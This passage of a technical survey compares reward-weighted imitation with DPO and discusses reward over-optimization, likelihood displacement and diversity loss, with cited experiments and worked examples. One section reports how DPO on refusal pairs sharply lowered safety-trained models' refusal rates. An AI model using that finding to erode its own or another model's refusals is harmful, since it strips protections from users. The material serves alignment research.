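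These results therefore support imitating good responses more than they support weighting by reward. Comparing VAR with plain imitation of the same responses would show how much the weighting adds, but neither the reward scores nor the benchmark averages include that baseline.

### Testing the explanations for VAR's lead

Using OffsetBiasRM for both the weights and the evaluation could favour VAR. This can't be the whole explanation, because VAR also did better on most models when GPT-4o was the judge, and the accuracy tests did not use the reward model. If the reward cancels from the weights, OffsetBiasRM would not influence training through them. A weaker connection would remain, since OffsetBiasRM was trained on OffsetBias and VAR imitates responses from that dataset.

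The judge's bias toward long answers probably helped DPO. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were about twice as long after DPO as after VAR. When the model was asked how to find out how much gas a car can hold, its long, partly irrelevant answer after DPO scored 60.8, while its short, accurate answer after VAR scored 31.7.

Poor tuning of DPO is a more serious concern. Du and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.000005 for both methods, which covers only the upper end of the range Tajwar and colleagues searched for DPO (0.00001 down to 0.0000001). Their DPO runs showed signs that the updates were too large. Validation reward tended to fall from early in training, and the 32B model's score dropped from 37.3 before DPO to 34.0 after it. Smaller updates might have reduced VAR's lead.

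VAR's median lead over DPO was smaller when training started from supervised fine-tuned models (4.0 points) than from base models (6.5 points). This pattern is clearest for Llama, where the lead shrank at every size and DPO led at 3B. It is inconsistent for Qwen, because DPO scored lower from the fine-tuned model than from the base model at three of the six sizes.

Tajwar and colleagues' account implies that DPO should do best when training starts from a base model, because base models rarely produce good answers to instructions. In their artificial problem, however, the reference policy generated the data, so good responses were rare there too. Du and colleagues trained all ten of their models on the same stored responses, so those responses can't have come from each model's own starting policy. Imitation can work well if they are much better than the base model's.

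In the earlier example, AWR made a good starting model worse by training it on poor data. If we swap the two distributions, so that the data average a reward of 2.00 and the starting model averages 0.95, the two targets also swap. At β = 1, weighted imitation then reaches an average reward of 2.67 and DPO reaches 1.85, even though both fit their targets perfectly. If supervised fine-tuning first moved π_ref to μ, the two targets would be the same, which is consistent with the smaller median lead after fine-tuning.

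But the methods also move different distances from the starting model. The KL divergence from π_ref is 1.82 for the weighted-imitation target and 0.45 for the DPO optimum. Lowering DPO's β to about 0.39 moves its optimum equally far and raises the average reward to 2.68, slightly more than weighted imitation's. A comparison at the same nominal β can therefore show a large advantage for weighted imitation that disappears when both methods move the same distance from π_ref.

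Imitation doesn't always beat DPO, even on data from stronger models. DPO beat Pref-FT on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 wrote some of the responses. The Mistral-7B model in that comparison had already trained on GPT-3.5's responses to other prompts, so it had less to learn from imitation than a base model would.

### Giving DPO an explicit preference model

Weighted imitation normally gets its scores from a separate reward model, while DPO uses only which response won. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested how much an explicit model contributes. They relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a reward model, whose preferences they treated as the true ones. They then trained DPO and an explicit preference model on the relabelled data, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoint.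 The explicit model's probabilities were closer to the true ones than those from DPO's implicit reward. It was also better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO's implicit reward needs more data than an explicit reward model because it is more flexible. The implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token over the whole vocabulary, whereas the explicit model computes one score with a single small layer. When they flipped labels at random, only the implicit model could memorize them.

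Their method, DP3O, passes the explicit model's probabilities on to DPO. If p̂ is the estimated probability that y_w beats y_l, DP3O replaces DPO's label of 1 with

α + (1 − α)·p̂.

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 0 uses only the estimated probability. Setting α below 1 also gives the loss a finite target for pairs with a single judgement. In the running example, judges prefer D to A 95 percent of the time. After one vote for D, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows. With an accurate p̂, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3/β for α = 0 and 3.7/β for α = 0.5. Past that gap the gradient reverses, as it does in IPO, but here the target gap depends on how strongly judges prefer the response.

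The table gives the average win rate against two sets of responses, those of the starting model and the preferred ones in the dataset:

| Method | Average win rate | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 |
| DPO fitted to reward differences | 64.6% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| DPO with new responses, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 |

Using the explicit model's probabilities closed about half the gap between fixed-data DPO and DPO with new responses. Every tested value of α below 1 beat ordinary DPO. Using an implicit model's probabilities instead gave worse results, so softening the labels does not by itself explain the gain.

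On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 15.1 to 17.6 percent with Mistral-7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 percent with Llama-3-8B. With Llama, its raw win rate was slightly lower than DPO's (15.3 versus 15.5 percent). In theory, the benefit also depends on the accuracy of p̂, because errors in p̂ add bias that can outweigh the reduction in variance.

Zhang and colleagues did not test weighted imitation, but their results mean that a comparison between reward-weighted imitation and ordinary DPO changes both the loss and whether training uses an explicit preference model. DP3O would be a better baseline for weighted imitation because both could use the same reward model.

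### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Every method should train on the same prompts, responses and scores, with several responses to each prompt. Training imitation on the best response and DPO on the best and worst, as Du and colleagues did, gives the methods different amounts of text. The baselines should include plain imitation of all the responses and of only the best one, to show whether weighting improves on selecting the best response.

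Developers would then run the comparison with responses from π_ref and again with responses from a stronger model, each time starting from both a base model and a fine-tuned one. Each method needs its own tuning of the learning rate and β, because the best values can differ greatly between methods. Reporting the effective sample size would show whether the weights are almost uniform, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, or concentrated on little more than one response per prompt, as in Tajwar and colleagues' artificial problem.

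The comparison should plot reward against KL divergence from the starting model, take scores from a judge not used in training, and report response lengths. Tajwar and colleagues' artificial problem comes closest to this design. They tuned the learning rates and plotted the known true reward against KL, but they used a tiny model and data from π_ref alone.

In the swapped example, weighted imitation's lead depends on the stronger model's data and disappears when DPO moves equally far. If a language model showed the same pattern, the difference between μ and π_ref would probably be the cause of VAR's lead. If VAR still led when DPO moved equally far, the cause would more likely be optimization or how the two losses affect responses outside the data.

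## Over-optimization of imperfect rewards

Over-optimization occurs when a model's true quality falls while its training signal keeps improving. To study it, researchers usually use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They train the policy on a weaker signal and score the results with the gold model. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that under RLHF the gold reward first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then falls (recounted in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026).

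Weighted imitation and DPO can both over-optimize by making overrated responses too likely. DPO can also move probability to responses outside the ranked data.

### Copying an overrated response

Suppose the reward model scores A, the worst response in the running example, at 3 instead of 0. At β = 1, the weighted-imitation target then gives A 69 percent of the probability instead of 10 percent. The target's true average reward is 0.64, below both the data's 0.95 and the 1.85 that correct rewards would give. At β = 0.5, A's share rises to 82 percent and the true average falls to 0.46, compared with 2.47 for correct rewards.

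The result depends on how common the overrated response is. The table compares this error with a different one, in which D is actually worthless but the reward model still scores it at 3:

| β | A overrated: fitted reward | A overrated: true reward | D overrated: fitted reward | D overrated: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2.15 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
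| 2 | 2.48 | 0.79 | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 0.64 | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 2.91 | 0.46 | 2.47 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 2.99 | 0.35 | 2.91 | 0.17 |

Overrating A does harm at every temperature because A is so common. D is rare, so when it is overrated, mild selection still improves the policy, mainly by favouring C over A. Stronger selection favours D over C, and the true reward falls. A small increase in 1/β changes the average true reward by that increase times the covariance between true and fitted rewards under the current target. When D is overrated, this covariance is 0.54 before any selection and slightly negative at β = 1, so the average true reward peaks at a β slightly above 1.

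The target can't be worse than the worst stored response, no matter how low the temperature is. The reward model scores only stored responses, whereas in RLHF the policy can find new text that the reward model overrates. A real language model might still generalize from an overrated response to similar ones outside the data, because it uses the same parameters for both.

### DPO as its own reward model

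If the judges overrate A or D in the same way and π_ref equals μ, DPO's optimum is the same as the weighted-imitation target, so the table applies to DPO too. But DPO's implicit reward is a function of the policy's own probabilities, so any error in it for unseen responses directly changes what the model writes.

As the earlier examples with missing comparisons showed, the DPO loss doesn't limit how much probability responses outside the data get. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network to choose a path through a tree with three options at each step. The network first imitated three paths and then learned from a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero once the gap in implicit reward reaches 1, all moved substantial probability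 to a few paths outside the data. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings moved different amounts of probability to those paths, as expected when many policies have the same loss.

### Where quality peaks

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 test prompts.

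With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL from the starting model increased. At low β, most of the 6.9B runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the exact peaks are uncertain, but the pattern recurs across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when a Gemma 2 model was trained with DPO or SLiC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

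The 1B model drifted furthest and over-optimized almost immediately. IPO generally stayed closer to the starting model than the other losses did, and at 6.9B it showed little or no over-optimization, which fits its finite target for the gap. Penalizing length did not prevent the decline, so longer summaries can't be the only cause.

The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also described these results. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and a and b as fitted constants, it is

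R(d) = d·(a − b log d),

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the fit doesn't show that this particular formula is correct.

Developers can't easily find the peak from the training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response was clearly related to the win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns against using validation loss to decide when to stop, because it is only loosely related to the quality of generated responses.

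### The gap between online and offline training

Over-optimization also occurs in online training, but at a higher level of quality. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline versions of IPO on four datasets, each relabelled by an 11-billion-parameter gold model. The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online version fitted a preference model to the labels, then used it to judge new responses from the policy.

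In both versions, quality rose and then fell as KL increased. The online version was generally better at the same KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset, even though the researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline version and only one configuration for the online version.

They then tested possible explanations:

- Offline IPO on a shuffled copy of all the responses from an online run improved little, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons. Better coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the gap.
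- Training on pairs of responses from the final online policy barely improved on the starting model, even though these responses were very good.
- Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying preferred responses in the dataset but worse at generating responses.
- Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly without closing it.

Data from close to the starting model worked best, and pairs with one response from the starting model gave better results than pairs in which both came from later stages of online training. This conflicts with DPO's theory, in which the optimum doesn't depend on where the responses came from. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails here because it assumes the data can contain every response.

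Later work suggests that the responses don't have to be completely fresh. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge:

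| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new weights every update | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On Math500, updating the generator only every 100 steps gave 58.9 percent. Lanchantin and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL. For the AlpacaEval models, they kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, which would exclude much of any later decline. The gap is therefore mainly a difference in peak quality, so preventing over-optimization might not close it.

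### Likelihood displacement

DPO can move probability from the preferred responses to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls while the loss improves.

A fall in the average log-ratio of the preferred responses isn't always harmful; it depends on which responses gain the probability they lose. If the reference policy was already trained on the preferred responses, this average is approximately −KL(π_ref‖π), so it has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiments, win rates first rose and then declined as this average fell.

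Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can fail badly even with a single prompt and one-word answers. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

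The cause is how the model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a hidden vector and scores each possible next token by the dot product of that vector and the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

Suppose each token vector is a single number: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden number in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. The scores change in the proportions +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which partly counteracts this.

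For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in higher-scoring groups and rose in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

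This can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from models that already refused most such prompts, and labelled refusals as preferred. In over 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

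If both stored responses to a prompt are refusals, weighted imitation's target would instead contain only refusals, so pushing down one refusal couldn't make compliance more likely. Razin and colleagues didn't test weighted imitation, but this suggests that the failure comes from the push-down term and not from the labels.

Mathematics is another risky area, because few responses are correct and the displaced probability is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning. Displacement can also persist. In an experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 percent of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21 percent under the paper's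 own method, SquaredPO, which strengthens the regularization on a preferred response as its probability falls.

### Remedies

Razin and colleagues got the best results in their refusal experiments by filtering the data. When they kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked.

Another remedy is to add imitation to the DPO loss, which the coverage theorems justify as a form of pessimism. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* calls this regularized preference optimization (RPO). When the imitated responses are the preferred ones, the update moves the parameters in the direction

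β·[(s + η)·∇log π(y_w) − s·∇log π(y_l)],

where s is DPO's usual factor, σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), and η sets the strength of imitation. At the start s is 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the upward push is 0.6 and the downward push 0.5. Once the gap in implicit reward reaches 3, they are about 0.15 and 0.05. Training therefore becomes more like imitation as it goes on. In the refusal experiments, adding imitation prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

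*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reweights whole pairs instead. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a term that rewards widening the log-ratio gap and a penalty on the square of the gap. If the responses come from the current policy, the penalty's gradient is proportional to that of KL(π‖π_ref). With stored responses, this proportionality fails as the policy moves away from the data, and the penalty can then lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

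Their correction, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by

(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w))·(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)),

with a cap on large values. If both responses fall to a tenth of their original probability, the weight falls to 0.01. A pair therefore has little further effect once displacement has made both responses unlikely.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on summaries labelled by a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, DPO and DPO with imitation peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. IS-DPO stopped moving at a KL of about 30 and did not decline. On other datasets, they measured win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's data and scores on two general benchmarks:

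| Method | Anthropic data, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with imitation (RPO) | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

Adding imitation did not improve on DPO in any column, despite its theoretical guarantee. IS-DPO's lead over DPO is modest. Its derivation requires responses from π_ref, but the benchmark models trained on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the responses. In that case, the weight still limits displacement but no longer corrects the KL penalty.

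Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, can be used without knowing who wrote the data. It trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the dataset and adjusts their probabilities to a common scale. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any model assigns. If one model gives an unseen response 60 percent and another gives it 2 percent, PEPO starts from the 2 percent. This removes errors that the models don't share, but not errors that run through all the data. PEPO did better than DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Its exact form generates responses by trial and error, which takes longer when the models' probabilities differ.

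It is less clear how much the reference policy helps. SimPO, a variant of DPO, has no reference policy and instead requires a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses' average log-probabilities per token. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that SimPO's loss, without the length normalization and the margin, corresponds to maximizing reward plus an entropy bonus. When they used that objective online, it often over-optimized, yet SimPO works well offline. In a DPO run on Pythia 1B, the reference policy's log-ratio between preferred and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range, so it acted much like SimPO's fixed margin. They conclude that a reference model is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to prevent offline over-optimization, though their direct evidence on offline training is limited. They also failed to reproduce the published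 results for χPO, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found that χPO resisted over-optimization at low β.

### The missing curve for weighted imitation

There is almost no direct evidence on how weighted imitation over-optimizes. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot true quality against KL for reward-weighted imitation on fixed language data. Tajwar and colleagues' artificial problem used exact rewards, and Du and colleagues' validation curves plot reward against training time instead of KL.

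The closest result comes from Tang and colleagues, who trained models to imitate the better of two responses. Online imitation still did better than offline imitation on most datasets, but on the chatbot comparisons offline imitation did equally well, or slightly better at high KL. Offline imitation of the shuffled online data also matched online imitation, whereas offline IPO on the shuffled data had not matched online IPO. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap between online and offline training for imitation than for contrastive losses.

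This test provides little evidence about overrated responses. The gold model had labelled the offline data, so there were none to copy. Selection was also weak, since the target for the better of two responses has a KL divergence of at most 0.19 from the data.

A suitable experiment would start with a gold reward model and train weaker reward models on different numbers of comparisons labeled by it. Each weaker model would score the same set of stored responses, several per prompt. Researchers would then train language models with exponential weighting at many temperatures, and with DPO on preferences drawn from the same scores. At regular checkpoints, they would plot the gold reward and the weaker model's reward against KL divergence from the starting model.

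A second set of imitation runs would take its weights from the gold model. If quality fell only with the weaker models' weights, the cause would be responses those models overrated. If it fell with both, the likelier cause would be overfitting to the few responses with large weights. DPO runs trained on the gold model's preferences would similarly show how much of DPO's decline comes from wrong scores and how much from probability moving outside the data.

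## Loss of diversity

Training on preferences often makes a model's answers to a prompt more alike. Researchers commonly attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence. For example, *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls supervised fine-tuning a mode-covering forward-KL objective and reinforcement learning a mode-seeking reverse-KL objective. By that reasoning, weighted imitation should preserve more variety than RLHF or DPO.

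Direction is only one possible cause of lost diversity. The target may be narrow, and training can concentrate probability on a few responses before the model reaches a broader target.

### Narrow targets

Weighted imitation, DPO and RLHF can all aim at a tilted target q. The ratio between two responses under such a target is

q(y₁)/q(y₂) = (p₀(y₁)/p₀(y₂))·exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β),

where the base distribution p₀ is μ for weighted imitation and π_ref for DPO and RLHF.

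Suppose A and D both have a reward of 3. Their shares of the data are 0.40 and 0.05, and the exponential is 1 for both at every temperature, so the target makes A eight times as likely as D. Lowering β removes B and C, which leaves A with 89 percent and D with 11 percent. Linear weights give the same ratio.

A reward gap of Δ between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under π_ref by exp(Δ/β). In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give the example of β = 0.001, a common setting in reinforcement learning. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They conclude that a model can lose diversity simply by solving its training objective correctly. The same calculation applies to exponential weights.

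Mild selection can slightly increase variety. The exponential of a distribution's entropy gives an effective number of responses, which is 4 when four responses are equally likely. With the original rewards, this number is 3.4 for the data, 3.5 for the target at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 0.5 and 1.4 at β = 0.25. It rises at β = 1 because selection shifts probability from common responses to rarer ones. If π_ref equals μ, these figures also apply to DPO.

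The temperature β also determines which good response is more likely under the target. C is five times as common as D in the data, but D's reward is higher by 1, so at β = 1/log 5, or about 0.62, each has 43 percent of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues used this calculation to predict that a simulated policy would switch between two good regions at β = 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

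A KL penalty leaves some probability on every response that the reference policy can produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that this prevents mode collapse. But a response 10⁴³ times less likely than another will never appear in practice.

Changing the penalty from KL(π‖π_ref) to KL(π_ref‖π) doesn't solve the problem. The optimum becomes β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ makes the probabilities sum to one, so responses with equal rewards still keep the ratio they had under π_ref. This penalty differs from the forward KL in weighted imitation, which measures the policy's distance from the target rather than from π_ref.

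### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which makes all sufficiently good responses equally likely under the target. It chooses the good response z that is most likely under π_ref, then gives every response y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

If A and D both have a reward of 3, π_ref equals μ, and β = 1, this raises D's reward to 5.08. A and D then each get 43 percent of the probability.

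They tested MARA by training Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and evaluating it on creative questions. The table includes a reward from a model not used in training and the average number of distinct kinds of answer:

| Method | Separate reward | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a similar online method | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
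| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version leads by about two standard errors. MARA did not improve semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. In a drug-discovery task, MARA increased the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834.

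Weighted imitation could similarly flatten its target by dividing the weights of good responses by μ(y), but this has the same practical problems as correcting the weights by π_ref(y)/μ(y).

### Fitting a target with two modes

The direction of KL can matter for a fixed target. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's comparison, a model trained with forward KL loses an old behaviour, while one trained with reverse KL keeps it. But the targets also differ, because the forward KL objective fits only new data and the reverse KL objective fits a mixture that already includes the old behaviour.

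Both directions would reach the same solution if they had the same target, because the model in this analysis can represent the target exactly. Whether the old behaviour remains would depend only on whether the target contains it.

In weighted imitation, the old behaviour's share of the target is its weighted share of the data. If 20 percent of the stored responses show the old behaviour, and their average weight is half that of the others, its share of the target is 11 percent.

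Training with reverse KL can lose an old behaviour even when the target contains it, because a sampled batch may include no examples of it. If the behaviour has 5 percent of the policy's probability, a batch of 32 samples has a 19 percent chance of missing it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that adding stored examples with bounded importance weights guards against this without changing the reverse-KL objective. They also find that TTT-Discover, a method that favours high rewards more strongly, can lose the lower-reward behaviour if its KL penalty is too weak.

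The textbook distinction between forward and reverse KL is more useful for models that can't represent the target. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a target with two peaks. A single bell curve fitted to it covered one peak under reverse KL and spread over both under forward KL. A model with a separate probability for each outcome matched both peaks with either form of KL.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why minimizing reverse KL at a low temperature β is especially likely to produce a narrow policy when the model can't reach the target. Suppose one available policy always gives the same correct answer and has a KL divergence of 5 from the starting model. Another gives varied answers, of which 95 percent are correct, and has a divergence of 0.5. Minimizing reverse KL selects the varied policy when β is above 0.011 and the repetitive one when β is lower. Forward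 KL would heavily penalize the repetitive policy for omitting the other correct answers.

This argument supports the common claim about weighted imitation, but how much it matters depends on how closely language models can match their targets. GX-Chen and colleagues treat the models as flexible enough for the textbook intuition to fail, whereas *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* assumes that a model cannot match its target.

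### Diversity lost during training

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. At several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the starting model, but others settled on 2, which can't be explained by the target. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

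In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace this kind of collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward. Suppose each response has its own logit, and training takes very small steps. The ratio between responses i and j then changes at the rate

d/dt log(π(i)/π(j)) = π(i)A(i) − π(j)A(j),

where A is the advantage over the current policy's average reward. If both responses have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains faster because the policy samples it more often.

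In the running example, suppose A and D have a reward of 1, and we combine B and C into one response with a reward of 0 and a 55 percent share. When average-reward maximization has reduced the combined response to 1 percent, A is about 77 times as likely as D, up from 8 times. D has fallen from 5 percent to 1.3 percent, even though it has the same reward as A.

Sinha and colleagues describe this ratio as growing exponentially. But for equally good responses, growth slows as bad responses disappear, because the advantages approach zero. In this example, the ratio still grows without limit.

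Weighted imitation begins similarly. If it uses the same rewards as weights, the ratio of A to D nearly doubles early in training. It then returns to 8, because the target doesn't change with what the policy samples. Stopping early could therefore leave the policy narrower than its target. A KL penalty also restores the ratio of 8 at the RLHF optimum, but its effect is weak when β is small.

DPO can also lose one of two equally good responses when the dataset contains only one vote between them, because it keeps lowering the losing response's probability. If judges split their votes evenly, the best fit preserves the ratio of the two responses' probabilities under π_ref.

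Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. With nonnegative rewards and no KL penalty, probabilities proportional to reward are then a stationary solution, so A and D would each get 50 percent. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region, while the corrected version found all four. The corrected version's distance from the reward-proportional distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO.

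The method estimates the probability of an outcome by counting how often it occurs in a group of samples. This works for final answers that recur, but not for long texts, which almost never repeat, unless developers first group similar texts together. The argument also concerns training on the policy's own samples, so it doesn't show that weighted imitation on fixed data must collapse.

### Measured diversity

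In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, an early study of diversity loss, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, though a measure of logical contradictions between summaries showed little difference.

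Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's on the measures of wording and meaning, so selection by a reward model alone can't explain the smaller loss of variety that RLHF caused across posts. They did not report how varied best-of-16 summaries were for the same post, which would be more relevant to weighted imitation.

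Raising RLHF's KL penalty made summaries of the same post less varied. This is hard to explain by the target distribution alone, because a high enough penalty should bring the target back to the supervised model, whose summaries are more varied.

How the penalty is implemented can affect such experiments. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding the sampled log-ratio between the policy and the reference directly to the loss gives a penalty whose average gradient is zero. GRPO's usual penalty also has a biased gradient. Kirk and colleagues added their penalty to the reward instead. This gives the correct gradient when the penalty is the sampled log-ratio, so a biased gradient probably doesn't explain their result.

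Later studies measured diversity after each stage of training in the OLMo family, whose developers release intermediate models. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that in two 7B models, DPO reduced diversity much more than supervised fine-tuning did, and that later reinforcement learning on OLMo 2 had little effect.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) found a different pattern in OLMo 2 7B for *I've Seen How This Goes*. They measured how hard it was for another language model to predict one response after reading the others, and multiplied the result by a coherence score so that random text wouldn't count as diverse. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the meanings of 16 responses per prompt from Olmo 3 7B models on 15 tasks. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage:

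| Model and evaluation | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, AlpacaEval prompts | 68% | 59% | 58% |
| OLMo 2, NoveltyBench prompts | 77% | 65% | 63% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The two studies use different metrics, so only changes within a row are comparable. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimizes forward KL, caused the largest drop in every row. The disagreement with *Mind the Gap* may come from the choice of metric. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of individual token predictions differently from the variety of complete outputs.

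The training data also affect how much diversity is lost. Olmo 3 Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, while Instruct started from the supervised Think model and was then trained on a broader set of sources. Instruct's supervised stage recovered some of the lost diversity, which left more for DPO to remove. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

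Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's effect to a mode-seeking reverse-KL objective, but Ji and colleagues classify DPO as forward KL. The measurements can't show which is right because each stage changes the data and the starting model as well as the loss.

Reinforcement learning applied directly to the Olmo 3 base model preserved an average of 93 percent of the base model's diversity. But the resulting models were much less accurate, solving 50 to 61 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think. A method that changes a model less will preserve more of its original diversity.

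Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct responses, 83 percent of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and under 10 percent on one programming test. Even when answers are correct, uniformity reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4.

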